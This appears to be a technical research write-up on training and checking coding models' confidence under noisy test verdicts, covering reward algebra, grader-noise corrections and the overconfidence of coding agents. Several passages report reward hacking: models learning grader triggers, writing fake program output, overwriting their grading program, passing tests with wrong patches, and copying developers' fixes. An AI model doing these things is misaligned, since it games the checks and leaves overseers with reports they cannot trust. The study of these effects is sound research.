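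Damani and colleagues prove a more general condition. Suppose a correct answer receives a bonus λ, and a proper scoring rule subtracts a penalty of S₁ if the answer is correct and S₀ if it is wrong. If the model's prediction p equals its true probability of being correct, its average reward is λp − pS₁ − (1 − p)S₀. As p rises, this average changes at the rate λ − (S₁ − S₀), because a small change in the prediction around the true probability has no first-order effect on the expected penalty. Answers that are more likely to be correct therefore never receive a lower average reward as long as λ is at least S₁ − S₀ for every p. For the Brier score, S₁ − S₀ = 1 − 2p, so a bonus of 1 is enough. For the logarithmic score, the difference is log((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no fixed bonus is enough.

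They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. For two thirds of the questions, they first removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. A second run used 15,000 math problems. The model wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
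| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Math, correctness reward only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Math, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The improvement came mostly from the reward. The HotpotQA model trained only for correctness had a calibration error of 0.37, which fell to 0.34 when it had to write the same analysis of its doubts. RLCR helped less with a newer model, Qwen3-8B, whose error on HotpotQA was 0.36 with the correctness reward and 0.23 with RLCR.

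*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026), an independent rerun on math, found a larger loss of accuracy. It trained models with the correctness reward and with RLCR. With RLCR, the calibration error of Qwen2.5-7B was 0.22 instead of 0.40, but its accuracy was 54.8% instead of 56.9%. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost more accuracy, scoring 52.1% instead of 59.5%, and its calibration error fell only from 0.35 to 0.29. The theorem describes the best possible policy, so it doesn't rule out such losses during training. One possible cause is that p² is nearly flat for hard questions, where the chance of success p is low. Raising p from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 to the average correctness reward but less than 0.01 to the average RLCR reward.

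### With test verdicts, the best reward is q²

When tests supply the grades, the same algebra holds with q in place of p. The average reward is q² − (r − q)², so the model does best by stating the pass probability q, which gives an average reward of q². Since q² rises with q, RLCR favors code that is likely to pass the tests.

Under class-conditional noise with a positive J, this is still the code most likely to be correct. In the running example (α = 0.10, β = 0.20), code that is certain to be correct earns 0.64 on average, and code that is certain to be wrong earns 0.01.

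The two goals diverge when some kinds of wrong code pass more often than others. Suppose a model can write a general fix that is 90% likely to be correct and passes 73% of the time, or a narrow patch that is 20% likely to be correct and passes 85% of the time. The expected reward is 0.53 for the general fix and 0.72 for the narrow patch. Training therefore pushes the model to write the narrow patch and rate it 85%, which matches its pass rate but is 65 percentage points above its chance of being correct. A plain correctness reward based on the same tests would also favor the patch, but it wouldn't train the model to report high confidence in it.

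### Why a Brier reward alone fails

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* compares 13 rewards on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. The table gives the model's accuracy under five of these rewards on a HotpotQA variant with missing sources and on the math dataset DeepMath. The last column follows from the formulas.

| Reward | HotpotQA variant, easy | HotpotQA variant, hard | DeepMath, easy | Giving up pays if the chance of success is below |
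|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% | never |
| Correctness minus Brier (RLCR) | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% | never |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 50% |
| Correctness minus logarithmic | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 65% |
| Brier alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

When the Brier score is the only reward, a model that reports its true chance of success, p, earns −p(1 − p) on average. This reaches its maximum of zero when an answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong, and a certainly wrong answer is much easier to produce. Damani and colleagues saw the same collapse when they took a model already trained for accuracy and trained it further with only a Brier reward. It learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, so it was perfectly calibrated but never correct.

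Doubling the Brier penalty in RLCR changes the expected reward for honestly stating a success probability p from p² to p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. A model that expects to fail more often than not then does better by writing "Unknown" and stating 0%. This fits the results on the HotpotQA variant, where accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. On BigMath, a math dataset, however, the doubled penalty hardly changed accuracy.

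A simple check for proper scoring rules is whether a correct answer rated 0% earns at least as much as a wrong answer rated 0%. RLCR passes because both earn 0. With the doubled penalty, the correct answer earns −1 and the wrong one earns 0, so the reward fails.

Test errors make giving up more attractive under the unsafe rewards. A coding model can be certain of failing by submitting an empty patch, but it can't be certain of passing, even with correct code. In the running example, the doubled Brier penalty makes giving up worthwhile when a solution has less than a 57% chance of being correct, compared with 50% without test errors. With the logarithmic penalty, the threshold rises from 65% to 78%. If the tests rejected more than 35% of correct code, the logarithmic penalty would make giving up worthwhile on every task.

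### A trap in the corrected reward

A team that knows α and β might try to correct RLCR by putting the debiased label d = (z − α)/J wherever z appears. The reward becomes

d − (r − d)².

This substitution is safe when the code is fixed, because (r − d)² differs from the full backward correction by d² − d, which doesn't depend on the probability the model states. But d² − d does depend on the verdict, which depends on the code, so when the model also writes the code, this term becomes part of what training optimizes.

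The best statement is still p. The average of (r − d)² at r = p is the variance of d, which is q(1 − q)/J², so the best average reward is

p − q(1 − q)/J².

In the running example, this is −0.184 for code that is certainly wrong, −0.189 for code with a 7% chance of being correct, and −0.184 again at 14%. Between 0 and 7%, worse code earns slightly more. The difference is tiny, but it discourages improvement on the hardest tasks, where an incentive to improve matters most.

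Substituting q = α + J·p shows when the problem arises. The reward equals

p² − p(β − α)/J − α(1 − α)/J².

The reward falls as p rises from 0 to (β − α)/(2J), so the trap exists only if false fails are more common than false passes. The trap can be much wider than in the running example. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.45, the reward falls until p reaches 40%.

Empty patches make the problem worse. In the running example, an empty patch always has the label −0.143. If the model gives it a 0% chance of being correct, it earns −0.143 − 0.143² = −0.163. That is more than an honest attempt earns on average if the attempt has less than a 23% chance of being correct.

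The full backward correction avoids this. It subtracts the unbiased Brier penalty, (r − d)² − d² + d, from d, which leaves

2rd − r².

This is the simplified RLCR formula with d in place of z. Its average is 2rp − r², which is highest at r = p, where it equals p², as with perfect grades. An empty patch rated 0% earns exactly zero. The trap comes from substituting d before simplifying, because the simplification relies on z² = z, and d² doesn't equal d.

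The forward correction is also safe. With the reward z − (α + J·r − z)², the model maximizes its expected reward by stating r = p. That maximum is q², which rises with p under class-conditional noise.

These results come from algebra and still need to be tested in training. The experiments by Damani and colleagues and those in the comparison of 13 rewards used uncorrected grades and did not include code. The comparison lists grading errors that "may seep into confidence estimates" among its limitations.

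### What noisy checkers do to correctness rewards

The experiments on noisy graders in this part and the next two used only a correctness reward. The model received z as its reward for each attempt and didn't have to state a probability.

Most of them used GRPO, which calculates an advantage for each sample by subtracting the group's average reward from the sample's reward and dividing by σ, the spread of rewards in the group. The advantages of a pass and a fail differ by 1/σ. Correct code passes more often than wrong code by J, so its average advantage is higher by J/σ. Training makes correct code more common if J is positive and wrong code more common if J is negative.

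*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Python tasks by training Qwen2.5-3B for 1,410 steps with verdicts flipped at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation tasks.

| α | β | J | Tasks solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 13.4% |
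| 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The two rows with J = 0.3 suggest that false passes harm training more than false fails do, and the formula J/σ offers an explanation. When a model solves 12.8% of its tasks, the false-fail noise leaves very few passes, so σ is small and the advantage of correct code is 1.56. The false-pass noise leaves many passes and many fails, so σ is larger and the advantage is only 0.68. (These figures are for large groups. In groups of eight, the size Rad and colleagues used, the gap is smaller but has the same direction.) The order reverses for a model that solves most of its tasks, so false passes may be the more harmful error only while most of the code is wrong. Rad and colleagues' analysis of late training also predicts faster progress when β is zero, the opposite of what their short runs showed.

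Their theory also predicts that noise with a positive J slows learning without changing the accuracy it eventually reaches. That holds only when training has no penalty for moving away from the original model, and many training runs include one. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that with such a penalty, noise lowers the accuracy at which training settles, because it weakens the reward but not the penalty.

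### Why group normalization cancels a correction

GRPO's normalization undoes any correction that only shifts and rescales the rewards, as the debiased label d = (z − α)/J does. Subtracting the group average removes the shift by α, and dividing by the group's spread removes the factor 1/J. If three of eight attempts pass, for example, each pass gets an advantage of 1.29 and each failure gets −0.77, whether the rewards are z or d.

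El Mansouri and colleagues instead divide the debiased rewards by an estimate of the spread that perfect grades would have. They compute this estimate by subtracting the variance that grading errors add from the variance of the debiased labels. On grade-school math with α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, Qwen3-0.6B reached 75.7% without correction, 75.4% with debiased labels and ordinary normalization, and 77.9% with debiased labels and their divisor. It reached 78.4% with perfect grades.

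They also tested a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the spread. In this version, the correction multiplies the reward by 1/J, which restores its balance with the penalty for moving away from the original model. With the running example's error rates, the correction raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy from 69.4% to 71.2%, compared with 74.3% with perfect grades. Llama-3.2-1B rose from 59.8% to 71.0%, more than the 65.7% it reached with perfect grades, so removing noise can't explain the whole gain. The larger effective step may also have helped.

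The gains on code were small. El Mansouri and colleagues graded solutions to a set of programming problems with a reward model, which is a language model trained to rate answers. They measured α = 0.53 and β = 0.23, and the correction raised accuracy from 9.0% to 10.5% for one model and from 8.6% to 8.7% for another. They measured α by inserting bugs into correct programs, and a grader may treat these bugs differently from a model's own mistakes.

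*Checking the Checkers* reports results by Cai and colleagues, who adapted both the backward and the forward correction to this kind of training. Their forward version needs only β. This can work because, for example, if a pass counts as β and a fail as β − 1, correct code averages (1 − β)β + β(β − 1) = 0 and wrong code averages −J, so α affects only the size of the difference. They estimated β during training by having a small language model recheck about 10% of the rejected answers. When the grader rejected correct answers in certain formats, the model scored 31.2 with correction and 20.4 without. With real graders, the gain was between 1.2 and 2.8 points.

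Checking only rejected answers works best when the grader rarely accepts wrong ones, as with rules that compare math answers. Test suites do accept wrong code, so a team would also need to review the solutions that pass to get β exactly. In the running example, with half of the solutions correct, ignoring false passes would give β = 0.18 instead of 0.20.

Normalization doesn't cancel the correction for confidence rewards. Attempts in the same group usually state different probabilities, so 2rd − r² isn't a shifted and stretched copy of 2rz − r². Dividing by the group's spread can still move the best probability to state away from p, as Ye and colleagues showed for forecasts. Damani and colleagues left that division out, and a corrected version should too.

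### Error rates move during training

Training rewards code that passes, which changes the mistakes the model makes. Suppose five sixths of its wrong solutions are plainly broken and pass 2% of the time, while the rest look plausible and pass 50% of the time. Then α is 0.10, and the plausible solutions account for 83% of the false passes. If training shifted the model's wrong solutions to that same mix, 83% plausible and 17% plainly broken, α would rise to 0.42.

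In general, one round of such selection gives

new α = α + (variance of the pass rate across wrong solutions)/α,

new β = β − (variance of the fail rate across correct solutions)/(1 − β).

Under class-conditional noise, both variances are zero and the rates don't change. Otherwise, α rises and β falls. Real training moves in smaller steps and also turns some wrong code into correct code, but it still pushes the remaining errors in the same direction. A team that kept using α = 0.10 after the jump would estimate a 46% chance of being correct for code that is certainly wrong but passes 42% of the time.

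Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) observed this drift directly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained small language models on decimal arithmetic, where the true answer is always known, and built different errors into the grader. Class-conditional errors mostly delayed learning. A grader that rejected correct answers in one format also mostly delayed learning, because the models stopped using that format.

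False passes that the models could learn to trigger did lasting damage. When the grader accepted answers that were only close, α rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every attempt then earned the same reward, so the models had nothing left to learn from and their accuracy leveled off. When the grader accepted any answer containing a certain word, the outcome depended on the word. *Checking the Checkers* reports that accuracy leveled off at 64% with a word that fitted easily into sound reasoning. Another word led the model to write fake program output with made-up numbers, and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 86% under a perfect grader.

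The error rate at the start didn't predict these outcomes. In one comparison, one grader caused a collapse, while another with strictly more errors caused only a plateau. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the damage depended on how often a model already produced the trigger and how much reward the trigger added. A trigger that worked only half the time didn't become common.

Zhang's experiment with the original MBPP tests provides useful contrary evidence because its false passes came from a real test suite. The share of false passes didn't grow over 400 training steps, or over 800 in a follow-up. Untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs, and the most common type of false pass showed no sign of deliberate cheating. The false passes inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, but on separate tasks the model scored only 0.2 points lower than one trained on the extended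 tests.

However, α can change even when the share of false passes is steady. Suppose 8% of all attempts are false passes throughout training, while the share of wrong attempts falls from 50% to 40%. Then α rises from 16% to 20%. Zhang's models were also small and their tasks short, so stronger models may find more errors to exploit. Larger projects also have tests that accept wrong code. *Checking the Checkers* cites an audit in which an automated attacker found wrong patches that pass the tests for 28.5% of the sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks. It also describes a small model that could overwrite the program grading it. By the end of training, the model did so in 99.9% of its attempts and solved 1.2% of its tasks.

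With a confidence reward, an exploit of this kind would also ruin the stated probabilities. Suppose the model finds a kind of wrong code that always passes. Under uncorrected RLCR, it earns the most by stating 100%, which gives a reward of 1, compared with 0.64 for ordinary code that is certainly correct. The full backward correction with the old error rates gives 1.57 and 1.00, which is about the same ratio. Judged by the tests, the model would look perfectly calibrated. Egashira and colleagues didn't train models to state probabilities, and *Checking the Checkers* notes that neither Cai's nor El Mansouri's correction has been tested on an exploitable false pass, even with correctness rewards.

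Grading more accurately helped only when it was done often. In the arithmetic experiments, with a perfect grader on every tenth step, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing a collapse required one on every second step. Even then, the model kept producing the trigger.

### Keeping the two jobs apart

A team can avoid the incentive problems by using the calibration score to train only the stated probability. Damani and colleagues tried this with the Brier reward that had driven accuracy to zero. They started from a model already trained for correctness and applied the reward only to the text where it analyzed its uncertainty and stated its confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, and the calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.03 for RLCR.

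They also trained a separate model to predict whether the first model's answers were right. Its calibration error was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on other datasets, slightly worse than RLCR's 0.21 on those datasets. On math, it matched RLCR's calibration error of 0.10 and was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.78 against 0.67.

Training a separate predictor leaves the code fixed, so the dropped term does no harm and giving up earns no reward. If the team also stops training the code-writing model before measuring α and β, these rates can't drift while the predictor learns. The code may still contain false passes that the earlier training selected.

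## How can calibration to true correctness be checked?

The usual check is a reliability diagram, which groups predictions into bins by stated probability and plots how often the predicted event happened in each bin. For a calibrated predictor, the points lie on the diagonal. A team that grades its solutions with tests can only plot how often the solutions in each bin passed, so its diagram shows calibration to the test results rather than to true correctness.

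The next table shows how the running example's tests (α = 0.10, β = 0.20, J = 0.70) affect two perfectly calibrated models, one calibrated to true correctness and the other to the test results.

| Stated probability | Truth-calibrated model: share that passes | Test-calibrated model: share that passes | Test-calibrated model: share that is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 10% | 0% |
| 30% | 31% | 30% | 29% |
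| 50% | 45% | 50% | 57% |
| 80% | 66% | 80% | 100% |
| 90% | 73% | never stated | never stated |

The truth-calibrated model appears overconfident at high probabilities and underconfident at low ones, while the test-calibrated model looks perfectly calibrated. If the true chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the truth-calibrated model has an average error of 8.3 points in the diagram and the test-calibrated model has none. Measured against true correctness, the truth-calibrated model has no error and the test-calibrated model is off by an average of 8.3 points.

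### Correcting each bin

Plotting (pass rate − α)/J for each bin instead of the raw pass rate corrects this and moves the 73% in the last row back to 90%. This is the Rogan–Gladen formula again, applied to each bin separately.

The corrected points need much wider error bars. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give an example from a health survey in East Africa, where 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate validation study, the test had missed 13 of 221 infected people and given a false positive for 1 of 32 uninfected people. Correcting for these errors lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance comes from having only 32 uninfected people in the validation study. The lowest bins of a reliability diagram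 have the same problem if the team measured α on only a few wrong solutions.

For code, suppose a bin holds 100 solutions and 73 pass. The corrected rate is 90%, with a 95% interval from 78% to 102%, even if α and β are known exactly. If α and β are estimates, errors in them shift many bins together. Overestimating β by 3 points raises every bin near the top by about 4 points, which looks like an underconfident model. More test runs don't remove this shift. A team should not choose α and β to make its diagram look straight, because that assumes the calibration it is trying to check.

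Rogan and Gladen's confidence interval accounts for uncertainty in the error rates, but *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* warns that the interval performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation. Edwards and colleagues suggest a bootstrap as one alternative. For code, this means repeatedly resampling both the graded and the audited solutions and recomputing the diagram each time.

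Random noise also increases the average calibration error, because this measure adds up absolute gaps. With 1,000 solutions spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model would show an average gap of about 3 points with true labels and about 5 points with corrected verdicts, so a reported gap of 5 points with corrected verdicts would not be evidence of miscalibration.

A corrected rate far outside the range from 0 to 100% suggests that the error rates are wrong for that bin. If 88% of a large bin passes, the running example's rates convert this to 111%. No mix of correct and wrong code could produce that pass rate with β = 0.20, so the team should remeasure the bin's error rates before clipping the result.

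Other mistakes can't be detected this way. Wrong patches that look plausible probably get high confidence and also pass more often than average. Suppose that 60% of the patches in a high-confidence bin are correct, and that α, the rate at which wrong patches pass, is 0.30 in that bin but 0.10 on average. Then 60% of the bin passes, and correcting this pass rate with the average α gives an estimate of 71% correct. A model that predicts 70% for this bin would look calibrated while being 10 points overconfident. Edwards and colleagues recommend estimating separate rates for each group in such cases, which here means auditing each bin.

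### Scores without bins, and expert checks

The true Brier score can be estimated without any bins. The backward correction gives a solution with stated probability r the score

r² + d(1 − 2r),

where d is the debiased label, (z − α)/J. For the two models in the table, again with evenly spread chances, the raw scores are 0.217 for the truth-calibrated model and 0.207 for the test-calibrated one, so the wrong model wins. The corrected scores are 0.167 and 0.177, which puts them in the right order.

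An expert-checked set kept out of training can test calibration without α or β, even when test errors depend on the task. The team can also limit the checks to predictions it acts on. For example, if it accepts patches rated above 97%, experts can check 100 of them, each from a different task. If all 100 are correct, the true rate for such patches is above 97% with 95% confidence. If one is wrong, 100 checks are too few to show this at that confidence. Checking a whole diagram takes many more reviews, since a margin of 3 points at 90% requires about 380 for that bin alone. I would use corrected verdicts for the overall shape and expert checks only for the bins where the team acts on the prediction.

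### Recalibrating with corrected bins

Recalibration that matches predictions to raw pass rates pulls a good model away from the truth. Penso, Frenkel and Goldberger (2024), in *Confidence Calibration of a Medical Imaging Classification System*, built a correction into temperature scaling, which adjusts all predictions with a single number. Their networks sort medical images into classes, such as types of skin lesion, and state how likely the chosen class is to be right. The method has four steps:

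1. Sort the images by confidence into bins of equal size.
2. Measure how often the network's choice matches the unreliable label in each bin.
3. Convert this share into an estimate of the true accuracy.
4. Choose the temperature that makes confidence match the estimated accuracy as closely as possible.

For step 3, suppose that a share ε of labels is wrong and that the errors are spread evenly over the other k − 1 classes. A network with true accuracy A then matches the labels at the rate

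(1 − ε)A + [ε/(k − 1)](1 − A).

Solving for A gives the Rogan–Gladen formula with β = ε and α = ε/(k − 1). The method needs only the average effect of the errors in each bin, so there is no need to identify which labels are wrong. When some mix-ups are more common than others, the method multiplies each bin's table of choices against labels by the inverse of the table of error rates.

*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (Penso, 2025) tested the method with 20% of the labels in the calibration set replaced at random. The table gives the average calibration error on clean test images, in percentage points, for one type of network.

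| Images | Before recalibration | Ordinary method, noisy labels | Corrected method, noisy labels | Ordinary method, clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 4.6 | 11.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Skin lesions | 3.5 | 18.8 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Colon tissue | 11.5 | 13.0 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

With noisy labels, ordinary temperature scaling made all three networks worse. The corrected method came close to the result with clean labels.

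The method used the known error rate in that experiment. In another, it estimated the rates while training on noisy labels, and it failed on the chest X-rays. With 5% of the labels wrong, its calibration error was 12.8 points, compared with 5.9 for the ordinary method and 4.3 for the corrected method with the true rates. More than 60% of these X-rays show no disease, and Penso knows of no reliable way to estimate the rates when the classes are so unbalanced. Without the healthy images, the corrected method again did better than the ordinary one. Coding attempts can be just as unbalanced when few pass, which is another reason to measure α and β in an audit.

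Temperature scaling doesn't suit a model that predicts success or failure, because it only moves predictions towards or away from 50% and so can't turn 73% into 35%. Platt scaling can make that change because it fits an S-shaped curve with both a slope and a shift. The same corrected bins could be used to fit that curve.

### How overconfident are coding agents about correctness?

The experiment by Kaddour and colleagues from the first section is a good test of these corrections because it measured overconfidence against test verdicts. They drew the 100 tasks at random from SWE-Bench Pro and had three models write patches. A second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, at three points during the work, and after seeing the finished patch. In another version, the reviewing agent had to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

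The table shows the estimates from ordinary reviews of finished patches. The fourth column corrects the pass rates with the running example. The last column gives the false-fail rate that would account for the whole gap between the pass rate and the average estimate if the tests never passed wrong code. This rate is 1 − (pass rate/average estimate).

| Model | Average estimate | Passed | Correct, running example | β needed to close the gap |
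|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 36% | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 17% | 0.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 24% | 0.56 |

The correction hardly changes the result for GPT and widens the gap for the other two models, whose pass rates are below the crossing point of one third. False passes would also raise the β needed to close the gaps.

Several audits of SWE-Bench Pro provide evidence beyond the running example. If Datacurve's 8.5% and 24% are α and β, the corrected shares are 39% for GPT, 20% for Gemini and 27% for Claude. But VentureBeat also reports that the tests gave a wrong verdict on about a third of the reviewed attempts. If the two figures were α and β, the overall error rate would be a weighted average of them and couldn't exceed 24%. Their sum is 32.5%, which suggests that they are shares of all attempts, unless someone simply added two separate rates.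 That reading still has the rounding problem. If it is right and half of Datacurve's attempts were correct, α is 0.17 and β is 0.48, and the corrected shares are 51%, 14% and 29%. The models are then still overconfident by 22, 63 and 32 points.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026) give a more generous estimate in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*. They had two language models compare each task's description with its tests, and flagged a task when both models found that the tests could reject a reasonable correct fix. They flagged 35% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks and 23% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks. For the flagged Verified tasks, they had a model loosen the tests' excessive requirements and then regraded 2,186 failed patches, of which 61% passed.

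Suppose each of Kaddour's three models failed every flagged task, 61% of those failed patches were correct, and the tests made no other errors. The shares of correct patches would rise to 57%, 44% and 49%, still leaving gaps of about 16, 33 and 12 points. These assumptions strongly favor the models, because agents pass some flagged tasks and looser tests also let wrong code through. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed then passed.

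The high pass rates of later models are further evidence against a very high β. According to OpenAI, the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If J is positive, an agent that passes 80% of the time can't have a β above 0.20. However, β may be unusually low for such agents. VentureBeat reports that two Claude models copied the developer's fix from the project's history in more than 12% of the reviewed attempts, and a copied fix passes even tests that reject other correct solutions.

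Evidence on false passes suggests more overconfidence. *SWE-Proof* (2026) compares patches with formal specifications, which are mathematical descriptions of what the code should do. On 242 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, an agent passed the tests on 61.2%, but a search for counterexamples confirmed only 17.4% as correct. If both are shares of all tasks and no failed patch was correct, then α, the share of incorrect patches that pass, is 0.438/0.826 = 53%. That rate can't apply to Kaddour's agents, because their patches passed less often than that, and with a positive J the pass rate can't be below α. The formal specifications may also demand more than the task descriptions do.

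Test errors may therefore explain part of GPT's gap, possibly more than half on the most generous assumptions, but probably not all of it. They may hide some of Gemini's overconfidence. With 100 tasks, the 95% margin of error on a 35% pass rate is about 9 points, or 13 after the running example's correction, which is too small for chance to explain the gaps. The best way to measure the gap would be to repeat the experiment on the 642 tasks that Dan and colleagues kept after correcting instructions and grading software, and to have experts check a sample of the patches.

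### Good calibration from an uninformative predictor

Kaddour's agents also had trouble telling good patches from bad ones. GPT's reviews of finished patches had an AUC of 0.58, where random guessing would give 0.5, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 0.70. Correcting for the running example's test errors raises the AUC only to 0.61.

Platt scaling reduced the calibration error of these reviews from 0.42 to 0.01. The curve it fits preserves the order of the predictions, so the AUC stays at 0.58. Because the original estimates contain so little information, the recalibrated ones have to lie mostly near the average pass rate of 35%. They are right on average but are little help in deciding which patches to check.

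Calibration can improve while the ranking gets worse. Between a quarter and half of the way through the work, Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 37%, its calibration error fell from 0.31 to 0.19, and its AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.52. Its estimates had dropped for successes and failures alike, which brought the average closer to the low pass rate.

The Brier skill score is designed to expose such predictors. It compares a predictor with one that always states the average pass rate Q:

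skill = 1 − Brier score/[Q(1 − Q)].

On the Brier skill score, a perfect predictor scores 1, the constant predictor scores 0, and a predictor worse than the constant scores below 0. GPT's reviews had a Brier score of 0.40, while always predicting 35% would have scored 0.23, so their skill was −0.76. None of the prompting methods Kaddour and colleagues compared beat the constant for any of the three models.

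In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) applied this measure to four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They calculated a model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the pieces of text in its program, for example by averaging them, and not from a probability the model stated. They converted these values to pass probabilities with Platt scaling or a more flexible rising curve, and always tested the conversion on programs they hadn't used to fit it. The table shows results for average confidence with Platt scaling.

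| Model and task set | Brier score before | Brier score after | Skill after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, MBPP+ | 0.459 | 0.248 | 0.001 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, MBPP+ | 0.300 | 0.224 | 0.001 |
| CodeLlama, BigCodeBench | 0.856 | 0.061 | 0.001 |

In the last row, the Brier score fell by 93% to 0.061, but always predicting 6.5%, the share of BigCodeBench tasks that CodeLlama solved, gives the same score. Across all models, confidence measures and conversion methods, the highest skill on MBPP+ was 0.041, and on BigCodeBench it was even lower.

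A ranking can still be useful when skill is low. On MBPP+, CodeLlama passed 46% of tasks overall but 66% of the tenth it was most confident about, although that tenth holds only 38 programs. But on BigCodeBench, none of the programs in its most confident tenth passed.

Noisy tests also lower the skill score. For a predictor calibrated to the tests, skill is the variance of its predictions divided by Q(1 − Q), and test errors multiply that variance by J². In the earlier example, where half of the solutions have a 90% chance of being correct and half have a 10% chance, the best possible skill is 0.64 against the truth but only 0.32 against the tests. Rathnasuriya and Yang acknowledge that their test results only approximate correctness. But even if MBPP+ had the running example's error rates, CodeLlama's skill of 0.001 would correspond to only 0.002 against the truth, and the best result of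 0.041 to about 0.12. Better tests would improve the measurement, but most of these predictors would still give little information about individual programs.
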